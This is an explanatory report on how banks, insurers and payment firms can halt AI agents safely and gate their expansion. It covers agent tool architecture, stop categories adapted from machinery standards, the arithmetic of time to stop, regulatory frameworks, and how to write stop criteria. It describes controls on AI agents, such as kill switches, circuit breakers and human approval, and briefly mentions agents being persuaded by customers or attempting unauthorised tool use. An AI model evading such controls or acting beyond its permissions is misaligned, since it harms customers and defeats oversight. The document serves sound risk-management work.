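# Stopping and expanding AI systems in customer-facing financial services

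## What safe stops and expansion gates are

A safe stop is a halt to an AI system, in whole or in part, that leaves customers, money and records in a known and acceptable state. An expansion gate is a decision point the system must pass before it gets new customers, new powers, a new use or less human checking. Banks, insurers, lenders and payment firms need both once they let AI systems answer customers, decide their requests or move their money. The two belong together because the longer a firm takes to stop a system, the more damage the system can do first.

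A firm stops or expands a workflow, which is the whole chain that serves a customer request, including the AI model, its instructions, its data and tools, the staff involved and the connected bank systems. The scope is wider than the model because a bank can change how a workflow treats customers by editing one line of the model's instructions, without changing the model itself.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly surveyed firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, meaning systems that can take steps in other software, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer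 outcomes, execute trades or start payments, even counting planned deployments. These figures describe only the firms that took part, and they include agents that never interact with customers.

### What a workflow can do to a customer

An AI system that can only answer questions cannot move money, but its answers can still harm customers. Computer Weekly's *Macquarie Bank rolls out AI agent to personalise customer support* describes an assistant, Q, that answers common questions about daily payment limits and processing times. If an assistant tells a customer that a transfer abroad is free when it costs £20, the customer may then make the transfer. The harm comes later, through the customer's own action, and the bank may not notice it. To put things right, the bank has to find everyone who received the false answer, which it can only do if it kept the conversations.

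Deciding a refund or a dispute goes further, because the output settles whether the customer gets the money. Wrong decisions cost either the bank or the customer money, and they don't always come to light. A customer who receives £30 by mistake has little reason to complain, and one who is wrongly refused may assume that the bank knows its own rules. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the decisions are right.

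A mistaken payment may reach a stranger's account before anyone notices. Starling, a UK bank, guards against this by requiring the customer's approval. The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches voice payments via AI assistant* (2026) describes a design in which the customer speaks an instruction, the assistant prepares the payment and the customer authorises it with a tap. Starling planned to bring the feature to all retail customers by the end of 2026. JPMorgan Chase has taken a different approach with Smart Cash, a tool that forecasts a user's cash flow and moves funds to earn a better return. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) describes it as a targeted pilot.

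One product can do several of these things. The assistant described in Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK's first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026) explains how to order a new card and sets up automatic transfers into a savings pot when the customer asks. So it makes sense to sort workflows by the actions they can take rather than by how sophisticated the model is. A simple program that can send payments is more dangerous than an advanced one that only drafts replies for staff.

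A bank can try to block a customer's own AI agent, such as Meta's assistant Muse, but it cannot halt the agent, because the agent is not part of a workflow the bank runs. *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that these agents log in with the customer's password and that the bank's systems cannot tell them from the customer.

### How an agent runs normally and acts wrongly

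A language model takes in text and produces text, and has no access to accounts on its own. The bank turns it into an agent by giving it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and some blanks to fill in. A refund tool, for example, might have blanks for the account, the amount and the reason. When a customer writes in, ordinary software sends the model the bank's instructions, the customer's message, some account data and the list of tools. The model returns either a reply for the customer or a request to use a tool, with the blanks filled in. The software checks that the request has the right form and that the agent has permission, passes it to the bank system, and sends the result back to the model as text. This process repeats until the model produces a final reply.

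Commercial products follow this pattern. According to the vendor's account in The Paypers' *Backbase rolls out Conversational Banking*, a product from Backbase, a Dutch supplier of banking software, lets the bank choose which data and tools agents can use, which actions they may take and when a person must approve. Some firms make the connections through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. The standard does not determine what an agent may do. The US broker Charles Schwab is developing connections that would let outside agents read balances but not move money, and IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that this limit would come from Schwab's permissions, not from the protocol.

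Suppose a bank has changed its fee rules but not replaced the old policy document in the assistant's data. A customer asks for £30 back. The model applies the old rule, under which a refund is due, and fills in the refund tool correctly. The permission check passes because £30 is under the limit. The account system credits the money and reports success. Response times are normal and no error message appears. But the bank did not owe the customer £30, and the next customer with the same fee will get the same result.

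Every automatic check in that chain tested form or permission. None tested whether the refund was right, because none of the software had the right answer. For the same reason, these checks can miss errors made when a model misreads a date or is persuaded by a customer. Technical monitoring can show a bank that the system is running, but somebody has to check the outcomes themselves to find wrong outcomes (false statements or wrong decisions that reach a customer).

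### An example bank and the terms it needs

Suppose a bank's assistant handles 20,000 fee-refund requests a week, each for up to £50 (the figures in this example are invented). It works under human approval, which means a member of staff accepts each action before it takes effect. The bank wants to remove this approval and also give the assistant 2,000 card disputes a week, in which customers challenge payments on their cards. It could still use human monitoring, where a person watches and can intervene, but a refund would then go through unless someone acted in time.

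The bank has set a tolerance of 0.5%, which is the highest rate of wrong outcomes it has agreed to accept. That allows 100 wrong outcomes in a week of 20,000 requests. The tolerance doesn't halt anything by itself, so the bank also needs a stop criterion, which is a condition, written in advance, under which a stated part of the workflow must halt. For example, if a check of finished cases finds too many errors, the assistant might have to stop issuing refunds but could keep answering questions. The bank writes the criterion in advance because it is hard to decide well during a fault, when the evidence will be thin, customers will be waiting, and the people who know the system best will often be the people who built it.

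While the AI is halted, a fallback serves the customers, which can be staff, a fixed-rule process or an earlier version of the system. The example bank has a decent fallback today because the staff who approve refunds know how to decide them. If the bank stops requiring their approval and moves them to other work, it loses much of that fallback just as it starts to depend more on the assistant.

The bank wants to make two expansions, removing human checking and adding a new use, and each needs to pass a gate. Good results on refunds are little evidence of how well the system would handle disputes. A stage is a defined level of use between two gates, with its own limits on volume, money and autonomy. At the bank's present stage, the system handles only refunds, 20,000 a week, of at most £50 each and with human approval. The shift the bank is considering is common. *The Mills Review*, published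 by the FCA in July 2026, observed that firms were moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

Residual risk is the harm that the firm can still expect, and the worst that is still plausible, with all controls in place. Someone has to decide whether it is acceptable. The definition includes both the expected harm and the worst case because they can differ greatly. At its tolerance of 100 wrong outcomes a week, the example bank can expect to lose at most £5,000 a week to wrong refunds, and only if every wrong outcome is an undeserved payment of the full £50. The worst case is much larger because a fault such as the outdated fee document can make a whole class of decisions wrong at once. If every request in a week were for £50 and the assistant granted them all, it would pay out £1 million.

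The accountable owner is the named person who answers for the workflow and has authority both to accept its residual risk and to halt it. The person who accepted the risk can then stop the workflow if the risk proves larger than documented. The firm cannot hand this responsibility to the software. Legal 500 reports that UK regulators, in a joint statement on personal AI agents, said an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

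### Hand-offs, outages and retirement

Handing one customer's case to a person is not a safe stop, because the system keeps serving everyone else. When a question falls outside what Macquarie's Q can handle, Q connects the customer to a person, who can reply later in the same message thread. Computer Weekly presents this as a feature of the service, and it is a good one. But a hand-off happens only if something marks the case as difficult, and the £30 refund under the outdated rule would have looked routine, as would the hundreds after it.

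An outage differs from a safe stop in that no one chooses when it happens or what state it leaves things in. A payment may have gone out with no matching record, for example. After a safe stop, the firm knows which cases were open and what happened to each. An outage may still do less harm than a fault that occurs while the assistant keeps running, since an assistant that is down grants no wrong refunds. The same fallback can serve for outages and safe stops, which is a reason to build it well.

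Retiring a workflow means withdrawing it with no plan to bring it back. A safe stop leaves open the possibility of a restart, perhaps at an earlier stage with lower limits, and preserves the evidence the firm needs to learn what went wrong. If managers treat every halt as a judgment on the product, they will hesitate to order one, and the delay will add to the harm.

### Why a stop can do harm

Cutting an agent off at once is sometimes the wrong way to stop it, and engineers who build factory machinery already use alternatives. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop, which are described in a manual from the motor maker JVL. Category 0 removes power from the moving parts immediately, and the machine comes to rest uncontrolled. Category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled halt and then removes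 it. Category 2 is a controlled halt with the power left on. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* gives the example of a normal production stop, after which the machine can start again at any point.

Cutting the power to a heavy machine can be dangerous because the machine keeps moving afterwards. The sudden loss of power can throw its internal parts out of step and can cause or worsen injuries and damage, according to Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops*. Under IEC 60204-1, a risk assessment determines whether an emergency stop must use category 0 or category 1. The American standard NFPA 79, which uses the same categories, allowed only category 0 for emergency stops until its 2002 revision added category 1. Category 2 does not qualify as an emergency stop, according to Control Design, because the power stays on and nothing further has to happen before the machine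 restarts.

These categories carry over to a bank fairly well. The equivalent of category 0 is to revoke the assistant's access to every tool at once, which can leave work unfinished. If the assistant has credited a refund but not yet closed the case, a member of staff may see the open case and pay it again. Another customer may have just been told that money is on its way when it will no longer be sent. In the equivalent of category 1, the bank accepts no new requests, completes or reverses the open ones, checks that its records match the money moved, and then withdraws access. A category 2 stop would pause the assistant but leave its access in place. That suits a planned pause to update a policy document, but it is a poor response to a suspected fault because one mistaken click could restart the assistant.

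The choice between an immediate and a controlled stop depends on whether the agent's next few actions would do more harm than interrupting the ones under way. If an agent is sending customers' savings to the wrong accounts, each payment it completes is another loss, so the bank should cut it off and sort out the records afterwards. If the fault is an occasional wrong refund of £50 or less, taking ten minutes to close cases properly does little harm. Staff or ordinary software should close them, because the agent itself is suspect.

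Restarting needs care too. Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function*, a manufacturer's guide, requires that a stop take priority over any start command and that resetting the stop not create a hazard. A bank that sends a weekend's backlog of requests to an only partly repaired assistant would break the spirit of the second requirement.

The comparison with machines fails in one respect, because a press that has stopped safely can usually wait for repair, while a bank's customers keep arriving after the assistant stops. Someone who needs £50 before payday is worse off for every day of waiting. So a halt without a working fallback is not a safe stop, even if the software shuts down cleanly.

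### How the speed of stopping limits the risk

Time to stop runs from the start of a fault to the last harmful action. It has three parts: detecting the fault, deciding to halt, and carrying out the halt. As a first approximation,

harm before the stop = harmful actions per hour × harm per action × hours to stop.

If the example bank has dropped staff approval and its requests arrive evenly through the week, the assistant handles about 119 an hour. A fault that makes it pay £50 on every request loses the bank about £6,000 an hour. Stopping the assistant within an hour of the fault starting limits the loss to about that amount. If the fault starts at nine on Friday evening and nobody notices until nine on Monday morning, the loss over those 60 hours is about £357,000. A faster off switch would have made little difference, because nearly all of that time passed before anyone noticed the fault.

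*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that 42% of banks lacked defined "kill switches" for AI models that cross preset boundaries. The figure comes from a survey by FT Longitude with the software companies SAS and Microsoft. The companies behind the survey have products to sell, which is a reason for some caution about the figure. In an interview for the research, Marilin Pikaro of the European Banking Authority warned that even compelling uses of AI should not advance faster than an institution's ability to manage the risks.

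Two banks could have the same assistant, error rate and £50 limit, but one can stop the assistant within an hour while the other needs a weekend. An accountable owner who could accept a loss of £6,000 but not £357,000 can let the faster bank drop staff approval. At the slower bank, the same owner would have to refuse, or lower the limits until the bank could bear the losses from a weekend of errors.

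## What the law and supervisors ask for

Regulators mostly let firms decide how quickly they must be able to stop an AI system. They do ask whether a firm can stop the system, who can intervene and who is accountable for the result, but the legal force of these expectations varies widely. The US framework with the most detail on stopping agents is not binding. EU law includes a clear duty to suspend a risky system, but that duty does not apply yet and would not cover a fee-refund assistant.

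### The OCC's framework for examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. On 4 November 2026 it issued a framework for the examiners who inspect those banks. The bulletin announcing it, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary customer assistants as well as more advanced systems. It has sixteen components, or topics for examiners to review, grouped under six pillars, and two of the components appear twice.

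| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human approval and monitoring; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
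| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human approval and monitoring; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and recover while service continues | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

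The OCC's supervisory framework addresses suspension under both purpose and resilience, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank may write down what the system can do and which circumstances call for human review or suspension, both before deployment and after a material change. For more consequential or autonomous uses, it may also document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system, keep serving customers and repair the harm. The written circumstances are close to stop criteria, and the tested arrangements amount to a safe stop with a fallback.

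A National Law Review article notes that the OCC's framework covers more than outages, recognising that a system can take harmful actions while running normally in the technical sense. The controls it mentions for agents include kill switches, rate limits (caps on how many actions an agent can take in a given time) and circuit breakers, which cut an agent off automatically when a measure crosses a limit. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds fallback processes that the bank has tested and permissions no wider than the task needs.

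Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that the OCC suggests banks state an agent's boundaries "in terms that can be tested". "May credit up to £50 to the account that paid the fee, once per fee" would qualify because a tester can try to make the agent break it, while "handles fee complaints" would be too vague to test. Acting outside the boundaries may count as a control failure even when the action looks reasonable. An examiner could therefore object if the example bank's assistant settled a card dispute correctly before the bank had approved it for disputes. The framework also includes something close to an expansion gate, since a use that the bank approved for internal research may need another review before it reaches customers. Morrison Foerster describes approval authority "at meaningful lifecycle gates".

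The framework distinguishes human approval ("human-in-the-loop") from human monitoring ("human-on-the-loop"). Greenberg Traurig explains that a reviewer may need expertise, information, time and the authority to reject, change, pause or halt an action, and that high volumes of approvals can undermine this oversight. Staff at the example bank currently accept up to 20,000 refunds a week, so an examiner would want to know whether they are assessing the refunds or approving them automatically.

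Under the framework, the board and senior management identify accountable executives and an owner for each use. A bank generally remains accountable for a system it buys from a vendor. Such a system can be harder to stop, though, because the agent may run on the vendor's machines and the vendor may depend on a model from a company with which the bank has no contract. The National Law Review article advises banks to consider whether they have sufficient rights to restrict or terminate the use of a vendor's system. Without those rights, the accountable owner could decide to halt an agent but have to wait for someone else to do it.

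### The four tiers, and how much weight the framework carries

The OCC also offers an illustrative scheme of four risk tiers. Tier 1, the most serious, covers systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or money. Tier 4 covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). The scheme does not require a scoring formula or a fixed set of controls for each tier. Greenberg Traurig expects examiners to look more closely at payment agents, real-time credit decisions and systems that release fraud holds (blocks on suspicious payments).

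If an American bank ran the refund assistant, it could not classify it as Tier 4, even with staff approving every refund, because the assistant works with customers' account data. Removing the approval would move it closer to Tier 1, but how much closer is debatable. A wrong refund costs £50 at most and the bank can sometimes reverse it, which suggests a modest tier, but a fault that lasts all week could cost £1 million, which suggests a higher one. The bank would have to choose which figure to base the tier on and defend that choice to its examiner.

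According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards or new supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown observes that the language is largely permissive, describing what banks "may" document or "could" consider. Greenberg Traurig nevertheless advises banks to consider whether their controls address the framework's themes. That seems sensible, because examiners may refer to it in coming inspections, and the laws behind those inspections are binding. A bank has the same legal problem whether an AI assistant or an employee misstates a fee.

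### Why the model-risk guidance leaves agents out

In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. It withdrew the OCC's general guidance of 2011, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models used to combat money laundering, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. The new guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described the guidance as applying narrowly to traditional models and basic AI, and said she expected other risk-management and governance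 practices to support the rest.

The technical reason for the exclusion is that standard validation assumes a model will behave consistently. A bank can test a credit-scoring model on past loans, approve it, and expect it to give the same applicant the same score next month. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and its supplier can change it without the bank doing anything, so a single round of testing before launch proves much less. The exclusion also had a practical reason. According to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, applying the old guidance rigidly to language models had created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment.

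The same article argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that didn't fit but took a risk by not replacing it. Examiners would still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents, and the bank would have no written guidance to work from. The agencies had said they would issue a separate request for information on AI. The OCC's November framework has since filled part of the gap, but only for banks the OCC supervises.

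The guidance can also cover only part of a workflow. If a lending assistant collects an application, passes it to a statistical credit-scoring model and then explains the result to the customer, the guidance applies to the scoring model but not to the assistant. The bank still has to be able to stop the whole workflow, because a false explanation can mislead the customer even when the score is valid.

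### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its decisions have no legal force. In June 2026 it consulted on a draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), and it published the final report on 15 October. The report sets out twelve practices. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), four cover governance across the company and eight cover managing a system from inception to retirement.

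The governance practices start with the board, which should align the use of AI with the firm's strategy and the risk it is willing to take. They also cover clear roles, the place of AI in the firm's wider risk management, and the firm's ability to adapt as the technology changes. The remaining practices include assessing how important and risky each use is, choosing suitable models, and testing and monitoring performance. A firm should repeat the risk assessment after launch, especially for agents. The FSB warns that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or new prompts. A bank can make either change in an afternoon without recognizing it as an expansion.

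Between June and October the FSB strengthened its advice on agents. In the draft, it had already suggested human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a threshold, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). In the final version, it asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and says more intensive oversight is critical for higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The oversight needed also depends on how autonomous and complex the system is and how well the firm can explain what the system does, as InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) explains.

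Neither an approval trigger nor a hand-off can replace a stop criterion. At the example bank, a trigger might send a customer's third refund request in a month to staff, but the assistant would keep serving other customers.

The FSB also dropped its draft advice that firms could adapt their personnel controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". The final report warns instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. Personnel controls such as spending limits and supervision depend on an employee's judgment and limited speed, although the comparison had some appeal because banks already know how to use them. A clerk works too slowly to make the same mistake 119 times in an hour. If her manager tells her to clear the backlog of complaints, she knows that this does not mean refunding everybody, and she would probably ask if a new rule looked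 odd.

### The EU's legal duties to stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, applies to "high-risk" systems, a category the Act defines by use. These systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, disregard or reverse their output and interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". That phrase is close to the meaning of a safe stop, although the Act does not define a safe state for a bank's half-finished payments.

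Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend that use and inform the provider and the authorities. A lender that discovered its scoring system was marking down applicants because of their ethnic origin would have to suspend its use and report the problem. A fault that only lost the lender money, such as overpaying customers, would not obviously meet the test. The Act treats a financial firm as having met the general duty to monitor a system if it complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law, so much of the detail comes from the firm's existing supervisor.

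The Act classes few customer-facing financial uses as high-risk. It lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Fee refunds and ordinary card disputes are not on the list, but a bank that used the same assistant to decide who could have a loan would have to reassess whether it was high-risk.

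These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring. A European lender that builds a stop for its scoring system before then is preparing for Articles 14 and 26, which do not yet apply to it.

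### The UK's general rules and Singapore's proposals

The UK regulates AI in financial services mainly through rules that cover everything a firm does. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the people who run a firm's main activities each have a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can take action against a senior manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The regime does not require a separate senior manager for AI. At the example bank, the accountable owner of the refund assistant might be a head of customer service who is not a senior manager under the regime. The senior manager above that person would still need to know that someone had the authority to halt the assistant, and that the halt worked.

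The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Firms must also monitor the outcomes customers get. A bank that knew its assistant was wrongly refusing refunds and left it running would probably breach the Duty, even though the Duty has no clause about shutting down AI systems. Stopping the assistant could also be a breach if it left customers with no other way to get help, because the Duty covers customer support.

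UK operational resilience rules come closer to setting a numerical limit. Banks, insurers and payment firms must identify their important business services, set the longest disruption to each that they could allow before customers suffer intolerable harm, and be able to stay within that limit. The limit covers how long a service can be down, not how long a fault can run. A firm that uses an AI workflow to support an important service therefore has a reason to test the fallback as well as the process for stopping the workflow.

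The *Mills Review* found that firms are moving towards AI systems that take actions. It is advice to the FCA and does not itself bind firms. The FCA runs live testing of AI with volunteer firms.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) opened a consultation on draft guidelines for AI risk management, with comments due by the end of January 2026. The draft would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risk. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The rating would determine the strength of controls such as human oversight, testing and monitoring. MAS proposed giving firms 12 months to comply after it issues the final guidelines. Breaching a MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS can take a breach into account when it assesses a firm's risk.

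| Regime | Halting the system | Human intervention | Named responsibility | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC framework (US) | Suspension, kill switches and tested fallbacks, as considerations | Approval or monitoring, scaled to consequences | Accountable executives and use-case owners | No |
| SR 26-2 (US) | Does not cover generative or agentic AI | Same | Same | No; it is guidance |
| FSB practices | Limits on what agents may do (June draft) | Risk-based triggers for approval | Board, with clear roles below it | No |
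| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Ability to halt in a safe state; duty to suspend risky use | Competent people with authority to override | Deployer assigns people to oversight | Yes; from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| UK rules | No AI-specific duty; follows from avoiding foreseeable harm | No general approval rule for AI | Senior managers | Yes, now |
| MAS guidelines (Singapore), as proposed | Controls scaled to the risk rating | Human oversight scaled to the rating | Board and senior management | No; MAS can weigh non-observance |

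### How much detail should regulators give?

Financial firms have generally asked regulators for principles rather than detailed rules. In its July 2026 response to the FSB's consultation, the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, asked that the final report stay "principles-based, proportionate, and technology-neutral" and that its practices and case studies not become prescriptive (GFMA, 2026). The association also welcomed the FSB's recognition that failing to adopt AI carries risks too. For instance, a bank without AI may be worse at spotting cyber threats.

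Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB's consultation draft was not meant to set an international standard or prescribe an approach. Voluntary practices can still become supervisory expectations over time. Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* predicts that the twelve practices will influence supervisors, and recommends that firms compare their own practices with them now. The American Banker article gives a precedent from the United States. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that the 2011 model-risk guidance was legally a "rule". The statute defines rules broadly, so that finding did not make the guidance binding on banks, but it suggests why the case studies in a non-binding report make firms so nervous.

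The House of Commons Treasury Committee reported in January 2026 that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers should have about the systems they are responsible for. This is a more modest request than a rulebook for AI. Senior managers may accept that the existing rules apply and still not know whether, for example, a monthly error report counts as taking reasonable steps.

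The industry has the stronger argument about numerical limits. A rule requiring every firm to be able to stop its AI within an hour would be pointless for a tool that drafts internal memos. It would limit the example bank's loss to about £6,000, but would be far too slow for an agent that could empty savings accounts in minutes. The critics are more convincing when they say that principles alone let a firm put off the work. The survey found that 42% of banks lacked defined kill switches, which is consistent with their complaint, although it can't show that stricter rules would have changed the figure.

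The UK's operational resilience rules suggest a way to meet both concerns. Each firm decides how long a disruption is tolerable, but it must write that limit down and show that it can stay within it. Regulators could likewise require each firm to set a limit on the time it takes to stop each workflow, and to test against that limit. Examiners could then compare the limit with the test results, and challenge it if it seemed too long for the money at stake.

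## Writing the stop criteria

Regulators leave firms to set most of the limits. A firm starts with an inventory of everything the workflow can say and do, because it can't set a sensible limit on an action it doesn't know the system can take. The ratings in the inventory then help the firm decide what kind of stop criterion each entry needs.

### Listing what the system can say and do

Writing stop criteria starts with a list of the agent's tools and their permissions, because the agent acts through its tools. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard whose lead author is a former acting head of the OCC. It sorts an agent's actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to reverse. Reading data and doing calculations rank lowest because they have no side effects. Drafts are fully reversible, blocking a card is partly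 reversible, and a message to a customer is hard to take back. The standard classes moving money as irreversible. Changing access permissions and creating more agents, which increase what the system can do next, rank near the top. The example bank's refunds count as moving money, although a credit to one of the bank's own accounts is easier to reverse than a wire to another bank.

Hsu and colleagues want a bank to list the actions an agent may take and those it must not. Staff can compare the two lists with the access rights in the bank's systems, and where they differ, the inventory should follow the access rights. For example, if the policy limits an assistant to reading payee details but its login also lets it change them, the inventory should include changing payee details. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes the related argument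 that a bank service agent's authorisation for an irreversible action should depend on what the action can do, not on what the request looks like. Changing a payee looks like clerical work, but it can send the customer's next rent payment to a stranger.

Statements also belong in the inventory. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework specifically flags hallucinations (false statements that a model invents) about fees, rates, account status and policies. The OCC's illustrative tiers put messages that an agent initiates to customers in the second-highest tier.

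Each entry then gets four ratings: the harm to the customer if it goes wrong, how fully the bank can reverse it, how fast the error would spread, and how easily the bank would notice. Reversibility appears in most published schemes. The January version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists it among the factors that determine impact and gives sending communications and making payments as examples of irreversible actions. Speed of spread appears less often, though Certavixx Technologies, a vendor that responded to the FSB's consultation, includes it. Speed matters for the refund assistant because a single fault can affect every customer who asks about the same fee.

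The ratings below are for the example bank and are invented.

| Statement or action | Harm to the customer if wrong | Can the bank reverse it? | Speed of spread | Would the bank notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a fee or a rule | Varies; the customer may act on it | Only if the customer hasn't acted yet | Fast | Only if someone reads the conversations |
| Reveals account details | High if they are another customer's | No | Fast if the account lookup is faulty | Often; software can compare the account with the customer |
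| Grants a refund | Low; the bank bears the loss | Partly | Fast | Rarely |
| Refuses a refund | Low for most, high for a customer short of money | Partly; a late refund doesn't undo a missed bill | Fast | Very rarely |
| Closes a case | Low | Yes | Fast | Sometimes, if the customer writes again |
| Passes a case to staff | Low; some delay | Yes | Slow until the staff queue fills | Yes |

The harm rating should reflect the customers least able to cope with the error. The FCA's 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers covers poor health, life events such as bereavement, low financial resilience, and low knowledge or confidence in managing money. Wrongly refusing a £30 refund annoys most people, but for someone at their overdraft limit it can lead to a failed direct debit and another fee. Paying a £50 refund by mistake can also hurt a customer in debt if the bank reclaims the money after she has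 spent it on food.

Some harm to vulnerable customers won't show up as an error. If a widow asks about the fees on her late husband's account, the assistant might decide the refund correctly but address the reply to him, and a check of fee decisions would pass the case. The bank could rate every entry twice, once for a typical customer and once for a vulnerable one, and write the criterion for the higher rating. It can't rely on identifying vulnerable customers in advance, because many never tell their bank about their circumstances.

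### Matching the criterion to the harm

A single event should be enough to stop the assistant if it causes severe or irreversible harm, or if it should be impossible while the controls work. If the assistant shows one customer another customer's balance, the bank can't take the information back, and the same fault may be exposing other people. An £80 refund is only £30 over the £50 limit, but it proves that the permission check has failed, and the next refund could be any amount. Hsu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to testing by setting pass-or-fail conditions called "floors". A failed safety floor blocks approval however good the average results are.

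An attempt that the software blocks is less serious because the control worked. IMDA suggests alerts for attempted unauthorised access and for repeated failed attempts to use a tool. Staff might review a single blocked attempt, while twenty in an hour might justify a halt. A bank that checks each action before it takes effect can count blocked attempts with little extra work. MAS proposed such a design in July 2026, called SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), which puts a checkpoint between every decision by an agent and its execution, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). MAS says the proposal doesn't represent supervisory expectations.

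The bank needs a limit on the rate of errors that it expects in small numbers. At the example bank's 0.5% tolerance, one wrong refund is no reason to stop. A rate criterion is slow, though, because staff have to check finished cases first, and a small sample can give a misleading rate.

A cap on money or volume works faster because nobody has to judge whether the decisions were right. Hsu and colleagues include transaction and velocity caps, which limit the size and pace of payments, among the controls on an agent's tools. Suppose the refund assistant normally pays out about £2,000 an hour and the bank halts refunds when the total passes £3,000 in any hour (both figures are invented). If requests arrive evenly, a fault that pays £50 on every request would reach the cap within half an hour. The weekend fault that cost £357,000 over 60 hours would cost about £3,000. A milder fault that raised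 the payout to £2,900 an hour would stay under the cap, and the bank would lose £54,000 over the same weekend. The bank therefore needs the slower rate criterion as well, and it may need different caps for day and night, since real requests don't arrive evenly.

Customers sometimes notice a fault before the bank does. A few complaints prove little, but five in a day about the same fee suggest a common cause. The bank has to count complaints by subject to see this, because five complaints a day about different things would be normal for a service with 20,000 requests a week. A stop criterion based on complaints works better for false statements and wrong refusals than for undeserved refunds.

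The bank should also stop the assistant when a control fails, even if no customer has suffered yet. If logging fails, for example, the bank can't tell whether the other criteria have been met or find the people affected. Human controls fail less obviously, when staff accept an agent's proposals by reflex. Hsu and colleagues argue that the bank should then treat the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. At the example bank's present stage, evidence that staff had stopped reading the refunds they approve would therefore be grounds for a halt.

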